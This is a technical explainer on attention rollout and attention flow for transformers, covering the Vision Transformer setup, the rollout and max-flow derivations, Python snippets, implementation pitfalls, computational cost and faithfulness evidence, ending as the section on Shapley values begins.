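# Attention rollout, attention flow and other ways of combining attention across transformer layers

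## What attention matrices record and why one layer is not enough

Attention rollout and attention flow estimate how much each part of a transformer's input contributes to its output. A transformer is a neural network that holds its input as a set of vectors, one per token, and updates those vectors over a stack of layers. A token stands for a word, a piece of a word or a small square of an image. In every layer, the network computes tables of attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from each other token. Drawing these weights over the input as a heatmap is an easy and very popular way to see what the model may have used. However, each table describes one step in one layer, and common models have between a dozen and forty layers. Rollout and flow combine the tables of all the layers into one map over the input. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) introduced both methods for language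 models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, and researchers soon applied rollout to images too.

### From an image to 197 tokens

The transformer began as a model for machine translation. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with very few changes and named the result the Vision Transformer (ViT). The model cuts an image of H by W pixels into square patches of P by P pixels, which gives N = HW/P² patches. A 224 by 224 image with 16 by 16 patches gives a 14 by 14 grid, or 196 patches. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, which is 768 numbers long in ViT-Base. The model then adds a learned position embedding, which encodes the patch's place in the grid.

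The [CLS] token (short for "classification") is an extra token that doesn't come from an image patch, and it brings the total to 197. It starts out the same for every image. After the last layer, the classifier receives only the final state of [CLS], so any information it uses from the image must have reached [CLS] by then.

ViT-Base has 12 layers, and each layer begins with attention. From every token's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together set the weight that i gives to j, and the value of j is the content that the weight applies to. In symbols, with one row per token in Q, K and V and with d for the length of a query:

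A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d), output = AV

The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1, so every token receives a weighted average of the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel units called heads, which have their own learned queries, keys and values. ViT-Base has 12 heads per layer, each working with vectors of length 64. The layer joins their outputs and maps them back to a vector of the full length, 768.

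After attention comes the feed-forward sublayer, a small two-step network that processes each token on its own. It moves nothing from one token to another. As Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, put it, attention mixes tokens while the feed-forward sublayer mixes dimensions within a token. Around both sublayers runs a residual connection, meaning that the network adds the sublayer's output to its input instead of replacing it. If we leave out the normalization steps, a layer turns the token vectors z into

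z′ = z + Attention(z), and then z′ + FeedForward(z′).

The attention step adds information from other tokens to a patch token's existing representation. Tracing information back to the input requires accounting for both.

### Reading an attention matrix

The table A is the attention matrix for one head in one layer, with 197 rows and 197 columns. Row i gives how much token i reads from each token, including itself, and sums to 1. Column j gives how much each token reads from token j. Columns have no fixed sum, and a token that many others read from will have a large column sum. In the vision example code from *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (Gosthipaty and Paul, 2022), the model returns these weights as an array ordered by image, head, reading token and token read, and the weights sum to 1 along the last axis. The axis order is worth checking in any implementation, since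 swapping rows and columns still produces a plausible picture.

For a single image, ViT-Base computes 12 × 12 = 144 such matrices, about 5.6 million weights. The usual heatmap uses only the last layer's matrices, averaged over the heads. It takes the [CLS] row, drops the weight that [CLS] gives to itself, and arranges the remaining 196 numbers in a 14 by 14 grid. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) defines an attention map this way. Weights from a single layer, used directly as a map, are commonly called raw attention.

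Even within one layer, a large attention weight on a token contributes almost nothing if the token's value vector is close to zero. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when there are more tokens than a head has dimensions, infinitely many sets of attention weights produce exactly the same output from that head. ViT-Base easily meets this condition, with 197 tokens and 64 dimensions per head. By their formula, a row of its weights can change along at least 132 independent directions while still summing to 1 and leaving the head's output the same. The matrix contains the weights the network computed, but much of their pattern may have no effect on later computation.

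### Why later tokens are mixtures

The bigger problem comes from stacking layers. Suppose that in a photo of a dog on a lawn, one patch of grass attends heavily to the patch with the dog's head in the middle layers, until 70% of its content comes from there. In the last layer, [CLS] gives that grass patch a weight of 0.4, so the raw attention map highlights the lawn. But if we treat contents as simple proportions, 0.28 of what [CLS] received came from the dog's head and only 0.12 from the grass. The weight applies to a position in the sequence, and the content at that position has changed since the first layer. Rollout calculates these proportions for every route at once by multiplying together the attention matrices of all the layers.

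Brunner and colleagues measured this mixing in BERT, a 12-layer language model. They used gradients to compute how sensitive each hidden vector is to each input token, then converted the sensitivities into shares. The median share from the input token at the vector's own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% by layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of the vectors had a larger share from some other input token than from their own.

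In the same paper, a simple linear map trained to recover the original token from its last-layer vector was correct 93% of the time. Like Brunner and colleagues, I see no conflict with the previous result, because a vector can retain enough information to identify its original token even when most of its content comes from elsewhere.

 For a heatmap it is the content that matters.

Abnar and Zuidema show how mixing affects raw attention. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They then replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed, a procedure they call blank-out. In layer 1, the attention weights of [CLS] agreed fairly well with these scores, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The correlation was near zero in layers 2 to 4 and 0.29 in layer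 6. Rollout and flow, computed up to layer 6, reached 0.71 and 0.70. The gain was smaller on a language model fine-tuned to judge sentiment, where they compared all three measures with input gradients and found correlations of only 0.09 for raw attention in the last layer, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that in ViTs with a [CLS] token, patch tokens stay tied to their own locations even in the higher layers, though the tie is weaker in models that average all the patches instead of using [CLS]. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also finds spatial information deep in the network, except that the last layer acts like a learned average over all patches. After that layer, a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of the validation images correctly on average. The last layer's raw attention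 can still be roughly matched to image locations, because its weights apply to the tokens that enter the layer, and those tokens are still fairly local.

Raw attention is harder to interpret in larger models. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2-g, a 40-layer model trained on unlabelled images. About 2% of its patch tokens had abnormally large vectors, mostly in plain background areas, and these began to stand out around layer 15. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position from one of these outlier tokens 22.8% of the time, compared with 41.7% for ordinary tokens. Yet a classifier given a single outlier token identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary token. The model had apparently discarded the local content of these patches and reused the space for information about the whole image.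 Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the position test and found a wider gap, with 7.6% accuracy for outlier tokens and 45.5% for ordinary ones. In another model, DeiT3-M, accuracy was no better than about 7.5% even for ordinary tokens, so they too retained little position information that a linear classifier could use.

*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) traces one way this happens. In DINOv2-L, certain background patches start reading heavily from [CLS] around layer 13, and some layers later [CLS] starts reading heavily from them. In the final layer, these patches receive 28.6% of [CLS]'s attention. That figure is partly a product of selection, because Ma and colleagues picked the patches for their high final-layer attention. Their intervention is better evidence. When they blocked patches from reading [CLS] at all, the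 share fell to 11.5%, although they did not directly change the weights that [CLS] gives to patches. A raw attention map of this model shows bright spots on empty background, and some of the information [CLS] reads from those spots originally came from [CLS].

### Three questions for a combined map

A combined map should give each input token or patch one score, and that score should refer to the original input, not to the representation at that position eleven layers later. People want different things from such a map, and much of the disagreement between methods comes from confusing three questions. A photo of a cat and a dog helps to distinguish these questions.

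The attention weights and residual connections are enough to show, at least roughly, where information could have travelled. If there are strong routes from both animals to [CLS], both will get high scores. These scores are the same whichever class one asks about, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out for rollout in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. A strong route also doesn't prove that the classifier used the information that travelled along it.

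Whether a patch affected the output is a causal question, and the direct way to answer it is to hide the patch and see whether the prediction changes. Attention weights alone can't answer it, because values, feed-forward sublayers and the classifier also affect the prediction. Atad and colleagues argue that no single token-by-token matrix can represent the whole network, since the feed-forward sublayers act across dimensions. Their own version needs a table with four indices, which they collapse into a matrix for viewing.

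Attention weights are never negative, so they cannot show that a patch counted against a class. For example, in an image of a cat and a dog, hiding the cat may well raise the score for "dog". The cat patches then affected the output, but a map for "dog" should not show them as support. Methods that can make this distinction are class-specific, meaning that their map changes with the class being explained, usually because they use gradients or pass a class score backwards through the network.

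### Faithfulness and the deletion test

A heatmap that neatly covers the dog in an image may still misrepresent how the model works. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either property without the other. If a classifier recognizes ships by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and look like a mistake, while a map that outlined the hull would be persuasive but wrong. People are unlikely to question a plausible but unfaithful explanation, which the paper suggests may be the worst kind.

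For relevance maps, faithfulness has a narrower working meaning: how well the map ranks inputs by their actual effect on the output. There is still no agreed way to measure it, as *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) points out for explanations from language models. The most common approach with relevance maps is the deletion test, also known as the perturbation test. It goes like this:

1. Compute the map for an image and rank the pixels or patches by score.
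2. Mask a growing fraction of them in that order, running the model again at each step.
3. Plot accuracy against the fraction masked, averaged over many images, and take the area under the curve.

The "positive" version removes the most relevant parts first. If the map is good, accuracy drops sharply early on, so a smaller area under the accuracy curve is better. In the "negative" version, which removes the least relevant parts first, a larger area is better because the model should stay accurate for longer if the map is good.

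Chefer and colleagues ran both versions with ViT-Base on the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set, masking from 10% to 90% of the pixels. Raw attention from the last layer scored 23.99 on the positive test and 45.55 on the negative one. Rollout did better on both, with 20.05 and 53.1, so combining layers helped on this model. These areas are comparable only within one set-up, and the masking range differs between papers. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) also uses 10% to 90%, but Atad and colleagues stop at 30%.

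Running the test in both directions can reveal errors that one direction misses. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) describes a map that wrongly assigns positive scores to the background and to an animal of a competing class. If those scores are lower than the target animal's, the positive test still removes the target first and gives the same result as it would for a better map. The negative test can expose the error because, with a map that gives the competing animal negative scores, it removes that animal first, and the model stays accurate on the target class for longer.

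## Computing attention rollout step by step

Rollout turns each layer into a table of proportions and multiplies the tables together. It needs one run of the model on the input (a forward pass) and no gradients. Abnar and Zuidema derive the table for one layer from the residual connection.

### One layer as a table of proportions

Let V hold the token vectors that enter a layer, with one row per token, and let A be the layer's attention matrix. Suppose that attention mixed these vectors directly, without transforming them first. Its output would be AV, and the residual connection would add V back:

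V + AV = (I + A)V

Here I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Each row of A sums to 1 and so does each row of I, so the rows of I + A sum to 2. Dividing by 2 turns them back into proportions:

Â = 0.5I + 0.5A

Row i of Â estimates how much of token i's new content comes from each token's previous content. The share from token i itself is one-half plus half the attention weight it gives itself. The one-half comes from the algebra rather than measurement, and other values may suit real models better.

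The assumption that attention mixes the vectors directly is strong. For head h, let M_h be the combined map from vectors to values and back to full length. With H heads, the attention step produces V plus the sum of A_h V M_h over all heads. This would equal (I + A)V, where A is the average of the A_h, if every M_h were the identity divided by H. That is impossible in ViT-Base, because each head maps 768 dimensions down to 64 before mapping back. The derivation also leaves out the feed-forward sublayer and the normalization steps. Abnar and Zuidema acknowledge making many simplifying assumptions and recommend caution in interpreting the results.

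### Why the product adds up all the paths

Applying two layers in a row gives Â₂(Â₁V) = (Â₂Â₁)V, so the later layer goes on the left. For L layers, the rollout matrix is

R = Â_L · … · Â₂ · Â₁

For two layers, a single entry of R is

R_ij = Σ_k (Â₂)_ik (Â₁)_kj

Each term in this sum corresponds to a path in which token i attends to some token k in layer 2, and k attends to token j in layer 1, with the sum running over every k. With more layers, the sum has one term for each path through the stack, equal to the product of the weights along that path. In ViT-Base, 197¹¹ paths (about 1.7 × 10²⁵) connect the final [CLS] token to any one input patch, and eleven matrix multiplications are enough to sum over all of them.

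The rows of R still sum to 1. Summing row i over j gives Σ_k (Â₂)_ik × Σ_j (Â₁)_kj. The inner sum is 1 for every k, so the total is the sum of row i of Â₂, which is also 1. The same argument works for each further layer.

The [CLS] row of R is therefore a probability distribution over the input tokens, which can be pictured as the result of a random walk. The walk starts at [CLS] after the last layer and goes down one layer at a time, choosing the next token with the probabilities in the current token's row of that layer's matrix. A patch's score is the probability that the walk ends on that patch.

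### The algorithm

For ViT-Base and a 224 by 224 image, the whole procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model once and keep the attention matrices of all 12 heads in all 12 layers.
2. Average the heads within each layer, which leaves 12 matrices of 197 by 197. Some implementations take the minimum or maximum instead.
3. Add the identity to each matrix and divide every row by its sum.
4. Start with the matrix of the layer nearest the input. Multiply it on the left by the next layer's matrix, and continue up to the last layer.
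5. Take the [CLS] row of the result.
6. Drop the entry for [CLS] itself and for any other special token, leaving 196 numbers.
7. Reshape them into a 14 by 14 grid, in the order in which the model cut the patches.
8. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring scores.

In Python, steps 2 to 7 fit in a few lines:

```python
I = np.eye(197)
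R = I
for A in attention:      # nearest the input first; each A is 12 x 197 x 197
    R = (0.5 * I + 0.5 * A.mean(axis=0)) @ R
heatmap = R[0, 1:].reshape(14, 14)
```

Dropping the [CLS] score in step 6 loses no information about the image, since that score refers to the token's fixed starting state. Gosthipaty and Paul drop two tokens' scores for distilled models, which have an extra token for learning from another network. Interpolation in step 8 smooths the map but adds no detail finer than a 16 by 16 patch.

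Each of the other rows of R is also a map, for the final state of a different token. Abnar and Zuidema used the row for a masked pronoun in BERT to see which of two people in the sentence it drew on. They also describe a version for a single head, which multiplies that head's matrix in the layer of interest by the rollout of the layers below, with the heads in those layers combined as usual. Computing a separate rollout for each head through all the layers would ignore the mixing between heads in every layer.

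Rollout can also skip the lowest layers. InterpretDL, a library of explanation methods, has a setting for the layer at which the product begins. If it begins at a later layer, the scores refer to the tokens entering that layer, which already mix information from different input tokens.

### A three-token example

This example uses a model with two layers and three tokens, [CLS] and the patches a and b. In layer 1, b attends mostly to a. In layer 2, [CLS] attends mostly to b, while a and b each attend only to themselves.

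| Layer and reading token | Attention to ([CLS], a, b) | With the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, [CLS] | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) |
| Layer 1, a | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 1, b | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| Layer 2, [CLS] | (0, 0.2, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) |
| Layer 2, a | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Layer 2, b | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The raw attention of [CLS] in the last layer favours b by 0.8 to 0.2. For rollout, use the layer 2 [CLS] row to weight the three rows of layer 1:

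0.5 × (0.7, 0.15, 0.15) + 0.1 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 0.4, 0.6) = (0.35, 0.335, 0.315)

Patch a therefore scores slightly higher than patch b. Its score is the sum of the contributions from three paths: 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.075 through [CLS], 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 by staying on a, and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 through b. Almost half of a's score reached [CLS] through b, and raw attention counts all of that toward b. Patch b gets 0.075 through [CLS], nothing through a, and 0.24 by staying on b.

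This calculation doesn't use the layer 2 rows for a and b, because the path has to start at [CLS]. They do affect the result if the code multiplies the layers in the wrong order.

### Getting the matrices out of the model

Step 1 used to be trivial, but current software often doesn't store the attention matrices. Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains that basic attention writes the full matrix to memory, which slows the model down. Optimized versions, called fused kernels, rearrange the calculation to reduce this memory traffic. They give the same output but may not leave a complete matrix to read afterwards.

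Hugging Face's Transformers library uses a fused attention function called SDPA by default, and setting `attn_implementation="eager"` when loading a model switches to the basic version. After updating timm, a library of image models, one user found that the softmax step was no longer listed among the readable layers. A reply on GitHub suggested setting the environment variable `TIMM_FUSED_ATTN=0` or calling `timm.layers.set_fused_attn(False)` before creating the model. InterpretDL collects the matrices from the dropout layer after the softmax, so it finds nothing if a fused kernel skips that layer.

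PyTorch's *MultiheadAttention* returns the attention weights only with `need_weights=True`, and by default it averages them over the heads. This removes the head axis, so code that averages over that position again averages over the query tokens. For a single image, this leaves one row, which PyTorch adds to every row of the identity matrix without raising an error. Setting `average_attn_weights=False` keeps the heads separate.

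PyHealth, a library for models of health records, raises an error if its attention rollout runs with gradient tracking switched off. Rollout itself uses no gradients, but the library's shared code for reading attention attaches a gradient hook.

### Mistakes that still produce a heatmap

The order of multiplication is the easiest thing to get wrong. Chefer and colleagues write rollout as Â⁽¹⁾ · Â⁽²⁾ · … · Â⁽ᴮ⁾, which looks like the reverse of the formula above. Both formulas are correct, because Chefer and colleagues number the blocks from the output, so block 1 is the last layer. Most code numbers layers from the input, so copying their formula into it reverses the product. *GMAR* (2025), which proposes a gradient-based variant, writes rollout as a product from layer 1 to layer L and doesn't specify which side each new matrix goes on.

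In the three-token example, the reversed product gives (0.35, 0.22, 0.43), which puts b well ahead of a. These numbers also sum to 1, so checking the row sums won't catch the mistake. A better test is to check that the code returns (0.35, 0.335, 0.315) for this example. The order of the layers in the list also matters. PnPXAI's *AttentionRollout* multiplies each new matrix on the right, which is correct only if its list starts with the last layer. Gosthipaty and Paul's function takes the layers in the order of the output dictionary, so if the software sorts that dictionary alphabetically, block 10 comes before block 2.

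Leaving out the division in step 3 doesn't change the ranking in ordinary rollout. Chefer and colleagues and *GMAR* both use I + A, which is twice Â, so over L layers every score is multiplied by 2ᴸ, or 4,096 for ViT-Base. The scores in the example become (1.4, 1.34, 1.26). The only risk is overflow, which would happen in a 24-layer model with 197 tokens in 16-bit arithmetic, where the largest number is 65,504. However, this all depends on every row of A summing to 1. Editing the weights gives the rows different sums, and leaving out the division can then change the ranking.

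The most common change is to discard low weights. *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a GitHub repository, offers this as a way to remove noise, along with taking the minimum or maximum over heads. It supports these changes with example pictures, which are evidence that the maps look better, not that they are more faithful. PnPXAI makes such changes the default. Its `AttentionRollout` takes the minimum over heads and sets the lowest 90% of each layer's weights to zero, although it cites Abnar and Zuidema as its reference. In a 197 by 197 matrix, about 3,900 of the 38,809 weights remain, or 20 per row on average.

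PnPXAI discards weights first, then adds the identity and rescales the rows, so part of the discarded weight goes to the residual connection. If a row keeps a total attention weight of m, the identity's share of that row rises from 1/2 to 1/(1 + m). Tokens that spread their attention thinly lose the most weight, and a row with no remaining weights copies its token from the layer below. In the three-token example, discarding the six lowest of the nine weights in each layer gives (0.556, 0.198, 0.247). Patch b again scores higher than patch a, because discarding removed two of the three paths that led to a.

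Rescaling scores for display preserves their ranking but can make small differences look large. Min-max scaling, a common choice, maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. In the example, a and b would get 1 and 0, so a difference of 0.02 would span the full colour scale. Gosthipaty and Paul divide by the maximum instead, which gives 1 and 0.94. With either method, equally bright patches in two images can have different scores before rescaling. Rescaling doesn't affect the deletion test, which depends only on the ranking.

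The map can also be misaligned with the photo. Gosthipaty and Paul's code resizes the photo to 256 by 256 pixels and gives the model the central 224 by 224, but then stretches the map over the uncropped photo. This shifts highlights near the edges by about 6% of the photo's width. Cropping the photo the same way before overlaying the map would fix this.

PyHealth's rollout method accepts a target class but ignores it, so that users can call rollout and class-specific methods in the same way.

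### What rollout costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the time complexity as O(d·n²) for d layers and n tokens. That is right for computing a single row, but multiplying the full matrices with the standard algorithm takes O(d·n³). PyHealth and InterpretDL both compute the full product and then keep only the [CLS] row.

If only the [CLS] row of the rollout is needed, the computation can start with a vector r equal to the [CLS] row of the last layer's matrix. For each layer below, down to layer 1, r is replaced by 0.5r + 0.5rA, where A is that layer's attention matrix. Each step multiplies a vector by a matrix, which takes n² multiplications. For ViT-Base, the 11 steps take about 430,000 multiplications, compared with 84 million for the full product. Both are small next to the forward pass, which needs roughly 17 billion multiplications to apply the model's 86 million parameters to 197 tokens.

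Memory becomes the bigger constraint with larger inputs. A 1,024 by 1,024 image cut into 16 by 16 patches gives 4,097 tokens, and the 144 attention matrices of a model shaped like ViT-Base would take about 9.7 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Averaging the heads as soon as each layer finishes reduces this to 0.8 gigabytes.

The single-row method can't use much less memory than that. It starts with the last layer, which the model computes last, so it has to keep one matrix per layer until the forward pass is over. Updating the full product during the forward pass requires storing only the current product and the newest matrix, but at this size it takes about 760 billion multiplications instead of 185 million.

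### From heatmaps to a training target

The original Vision Transformer paper already used rollout for its heatmaps, with a larger model called ViT-L/16. Its short description of the method, which Gosthipaty and Paul quote, includes averaging the heads and multiplying the layers but not adding the identity matrix. Following that description literally would give (0, 0.84, 0.16) in the three-token example, a much bigger lead for token a. Gosthipaty and Paul's code does add the identity matrix. They applied it to several models and thought DeiT, a ViT trained with heavier data augmentation, had the best-looking map.

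Researchers still use rollout when they want a map based only on the forward pass. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it for ViT instead of methods that add gradients, on the grounds that rollout stays closest to the model's own routing between tokens. It doesn't apply rollout to Swin-Tiny, which has no [CLS] token and computes attention within separate windows of the image.

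Every step of rollout is differentiable, so training can adjust a model's weights to change its rollout map. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (Knights, 2026) did this with ViT-B/16 and a dataset that uses mouse data to approximate where people look in 10,000 training photos. The training loss gave equal weight to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the rollout map and the human map, and to a penalty on changes to the final state of [CLS]. Training updated only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the parameters.

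On 5,000 other photos, the tuned model's rollout maps matched the human maps better on all five of Knights's measures than maps from the original model or from a control model trained on human maps from the wrong photos. Accuracy on ImageNet stayed effectively the same. The original model's maps put slightly more weight per pixel on large objects than on small ones. After tuning, the maps favored small objects, as people do. Knights argues that the model can't have been merely imitating the human maps, since the training loss didn't include object size.

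I don't think this rules out imitation, because the human maps that the model learned to match include a preference for small objects. Knights also measured that preference on rollout maps, which the training had changed. The second part of the loss kept the final [CLS] state, the classifier's only input, close to the original. The experiment shows that training can make rollout maps more human-like with almost no effect on accuracy, so a human-like map is weak evidence that the model classifies images the way people do.

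## Computing attention flow as a maximum flow

Attention flow starts from the same matrices as rollout, with the heads averaged and the residual connection added, but treats each weight as a capacity. A weight of 0.4, which in rollout means that 40% of a token's content comes from that source, is here only an upper limit on how much can pass along that connection. An input token's score is the largest total amount that can flow between it and the final [CLS] token within these limits.

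### From attention matrices to a flow network

A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge has a capacity, one node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns each edge an amount no greater than its capacity. At every node except the source and the sink, the amount coming in must equal the amount going out, a rule called conservation. The value of a flow is the total that leaves the source, and a maximum flow is one with the highest possible value.

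Abnar and Zuidema build the network with one node for each input token and one for each token after every layer. An edge runs from token i after a layer to token j before it, and its capacity is the entry Â_ij of that layer's matrix. For ViT-Base this gives 13 × 197 = 2,561 nodes and 12 × 197² = 465,708 edges. The source is the final [CLS] token and the sink is one input token, so a full map requires solving 197 maximum-flow problems.

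Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) formalized this construction in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*. Their edges run upwards from the input, but reversing every edge doesn't change the value of the maximum flow. They also allow a set of input tokens to share one source, which is connected to each token by an edge of unlimited capacity.

Any standard maximum-flow algorithm will do. The oldest, the Ford–Fulkerson method, goes like this:

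1. Start with no flow on any edge.
2. Find a path from source to sink on which every edge has spare capacity, and send as much along it as the tightest edge allows.
3. Repeat until no such path remains. A path may also go backwards along an edge that already carries flow, which cancels some of that flow and reroutes it.

With NetworkX, the Python graph library that Metzger and colleagues used, one score takes a few lines:

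```python
import networkx as nx

def attention_flow(A_hat, j):     # A_hat: matrices with the residual, nearest the input first
    G = nx.DiGraph()
    for l, A in enumerate(A_hat, start=1):
        for i in range(len(A)):
            for k in range(len(A)):
                G.add_edge((l, i), (l - 1, k), capacity=A[i, k])
    return nx.maximum_flow_value(G, (len(A_hat), 0), (0, j))
```

### The three-token example again

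In the example from the previous section, the final [CLS] token has edges of 0.5 to [CLS], 0.1 to patch a and 0.4 to patch b. One level down, [CLS] has edges of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 to the input tokens [CLS], a and b, a has a single edge of 1 to itself, and b has edges of 0.4 to a and 0.6 to itself.

Three routes lead to input patch a, and each can carry as much as its tightest edge:

- through [CLS]: min(0.5, 0.15) = 0.15
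- through a: min(0.1, 1) = 0.1
- through b: min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4

The maximum flow to a is therefore 0.65. For b it is 0.15 + 0.4 = 0.55, and for [CLS] it is 0.5.

These scores add up to 1.7, although the edges leaving the final [CLS] token can carry only 1 in total. Each score is calculated separately using the network's full capacity, so the 0.4 edge from [CLS] to b counts in full towards both a's score and b's. Flow scores can therefore rank tokens, but they aren't shares of a total.

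Rollout multiplies the weights along a path, while flow takes the smallest of them. The route to a through b is worth 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 in rollout and 0.4 in flow. The difference grows with depth. For a chain of ten edges, each with weight 0.5, rollout gives about 0.001 and flow gives 0.5. A token's flow score can never be lower than its rollout score, because the amounts that rollout sends along each edge obey conservation and stay within the capacities. They therefore form a valid flow, and the maximum flow must be at least as large.

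### Why the routes do not simply add up

Adding up the three routes to a worked because no two of them share an edge, but with a third layer some routes do. Suppose a new top layer gives [CLS] the weights (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), residual included. Five routes then lead from the final [CLS] token to input patch a, with bottlenecks of 0.15, 0.1, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.05. The routes with bottlenecks of 0.4 and 0.2 that pass through b after layer 1 both end on the same edge from b to a, which has a capacity of only 0.4, so the maximum flow is 0.85.

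Xiao, Zhang and Fang (2026), in *A Complete Characterization of Convexity in Flow Games*, proved exactly when the bottlenecks add up. After removing edges that lie on no route, the network must contain no cycles, routes that have merged must never branch again, and every shared edge must have enough capacity for all the routes through it at full strength. The three-layer example meets the branching condition but fails the capacity condition. Attention networks with four or more layers and no zero weights also fail the branching condition, because a token in a middle layer attends to many tokens and many tokens attend to it. Computing flow in a real model therefore requires a maximum-flow algorithm.

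A cut is a set of edges whose removal separates the source from the sink. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, the maximum flow equals the total capacity of the smallest cut, so the capacity of any cut is an upper limit on the score. In an encoder such as ViT, the edges leaving the final [CLS] token add up to 1, so no score can exceed 1. The edges arriving at an input token add up to its column sum in layer 1, including the residual, so that token's score can't exceed this sum. In the three-layer example, patch b's score of 0.75 equals its column sum, so adding more layers on top can't raise it.

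These ceilings probably make flow maps flatter. If attention is perfectly even, three layers are enough to give every patch in a 197-token model a score of 0.997, which leaves almost no room for an important patch to score higher. Abnar and Zuidema saw a milder version of this in their maps, where flow spread scores over the most attended tokens without sharp distinctions and rollout was more focused.

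### What flow costs

Abnar and Zuidema give the running time of rollout as O(dn²) and that of flow as O(d²n⁴), for d layers and n tokens. The bound for flow follows if the algorithm's running time grows with the number of nodes times the number of edges, since it then takes about dn × dn² = d²n³ steps for each of the n input tokens. For ViT-Base, d²n⁴ is about 2.2 × 10¹¹, compared with 466,000 for dn². Doubling the number of tokens multiplies the bound for rollout by 4 and the bound for flow by 16.

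Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, measured a similar gap in running time between flow and rollout on 28-layer language models with question-answering prompts. Scoring all the tokens of a prompt took about 73 seconds with flow and 0.1 milliseconds with rollout, excluding the model's forward pass. These models were decoders, in which tokens attend only to earlier tokens and flow mostly reflects position. The bottleneck of the single widest route, a score that is much faster to compute, matched the effect of replacing tokens far better than flow did.

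Metzger and colleagues needed one to two seconds to compute attention flow for a short sentence in GPT-2. For larger inputs, they suggest shrinking the network by skipping or averaging layers, or by merging neighbouring tokens such as "predict" and "ed". They present these as heuristics and report no tests of how much they change the scores.

### The 2020 experiment

Abnar and Zuidema argued that flow is worth the extra computation. Their main test used the six-layer verb-prediction model described earlier, which has eight heads per layer and vectors of length 128, and is 96% accurate. The task makes a good test because grammar determines which word the prediction should depend on. In "the key to the cabinets", the model should use "key" and ignore "cabinets".

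For 2,000 test sentences, they compared the [CLS] token's scores at each layer with the blank-out scores and with the input gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 3 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradient, layer 1 | Gradient, layer 3 | Gradient, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
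| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Both methods clearly outperform the last layer's raw attention. Flow matches rollout on blank-out and does better on gradients. It reaches a blank-out correlation of 0.70 at layer 3, while rollout reaches that only at layer 5. Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable. They suggest that treating the weights as strict proportions adds precision that the simplified model of the network can't support.

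However, raw attention in layer 1, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.53, nearly matches rollout over all six layers without combining any layers. The other layer 1 figures show that this comparison isn't quite fair to rollout. In that layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which halves every weight in the [CLS] row and then raises the weight of [CLS] on itself. The other tokens stay in the same order, so the whole drop from 0.69 to 0.32 comes from the rank of [CLS], which is not a word in the sentence. Leaving [CLS] out of the correlations would have given a cleaner test of all three methods.

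The advantage also shrank on the larger sentiment model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. At the last layer, all three methods correlated poorly with gradients (below 0.15). These correlations are too close to rank the methods, given 100 sentences and a standard deviation of about 0.2.

The remaining evidence consists of single examples. Abnar and Zuidema masked a pronoun in two sentences and checked whether BERT's attention favoured the person who matched its predicted pronoun. Rollout and flow both favoured the matching person in "The author talked to Sara about [mask] book", but only flow did in "Mary convinced John of [mask] love". Metzger and colleagues trained a transformer to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. In "b or (a and not a)", the part in brackets can never be true, and flow gave its tokens low scores wherever that part appeared in the formula.

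### Is a flow score a Shapley value?

A separate argument for attention flow comes from game theory. The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. It gives each player the amount by which the payoff rises when they join, averaged over every possible joining order because that amount can depend on who has already joined. It is the only rule that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole payoff, players who always make the same difference get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and when two games are combined by adding their payoffs, each player's shares add up too.

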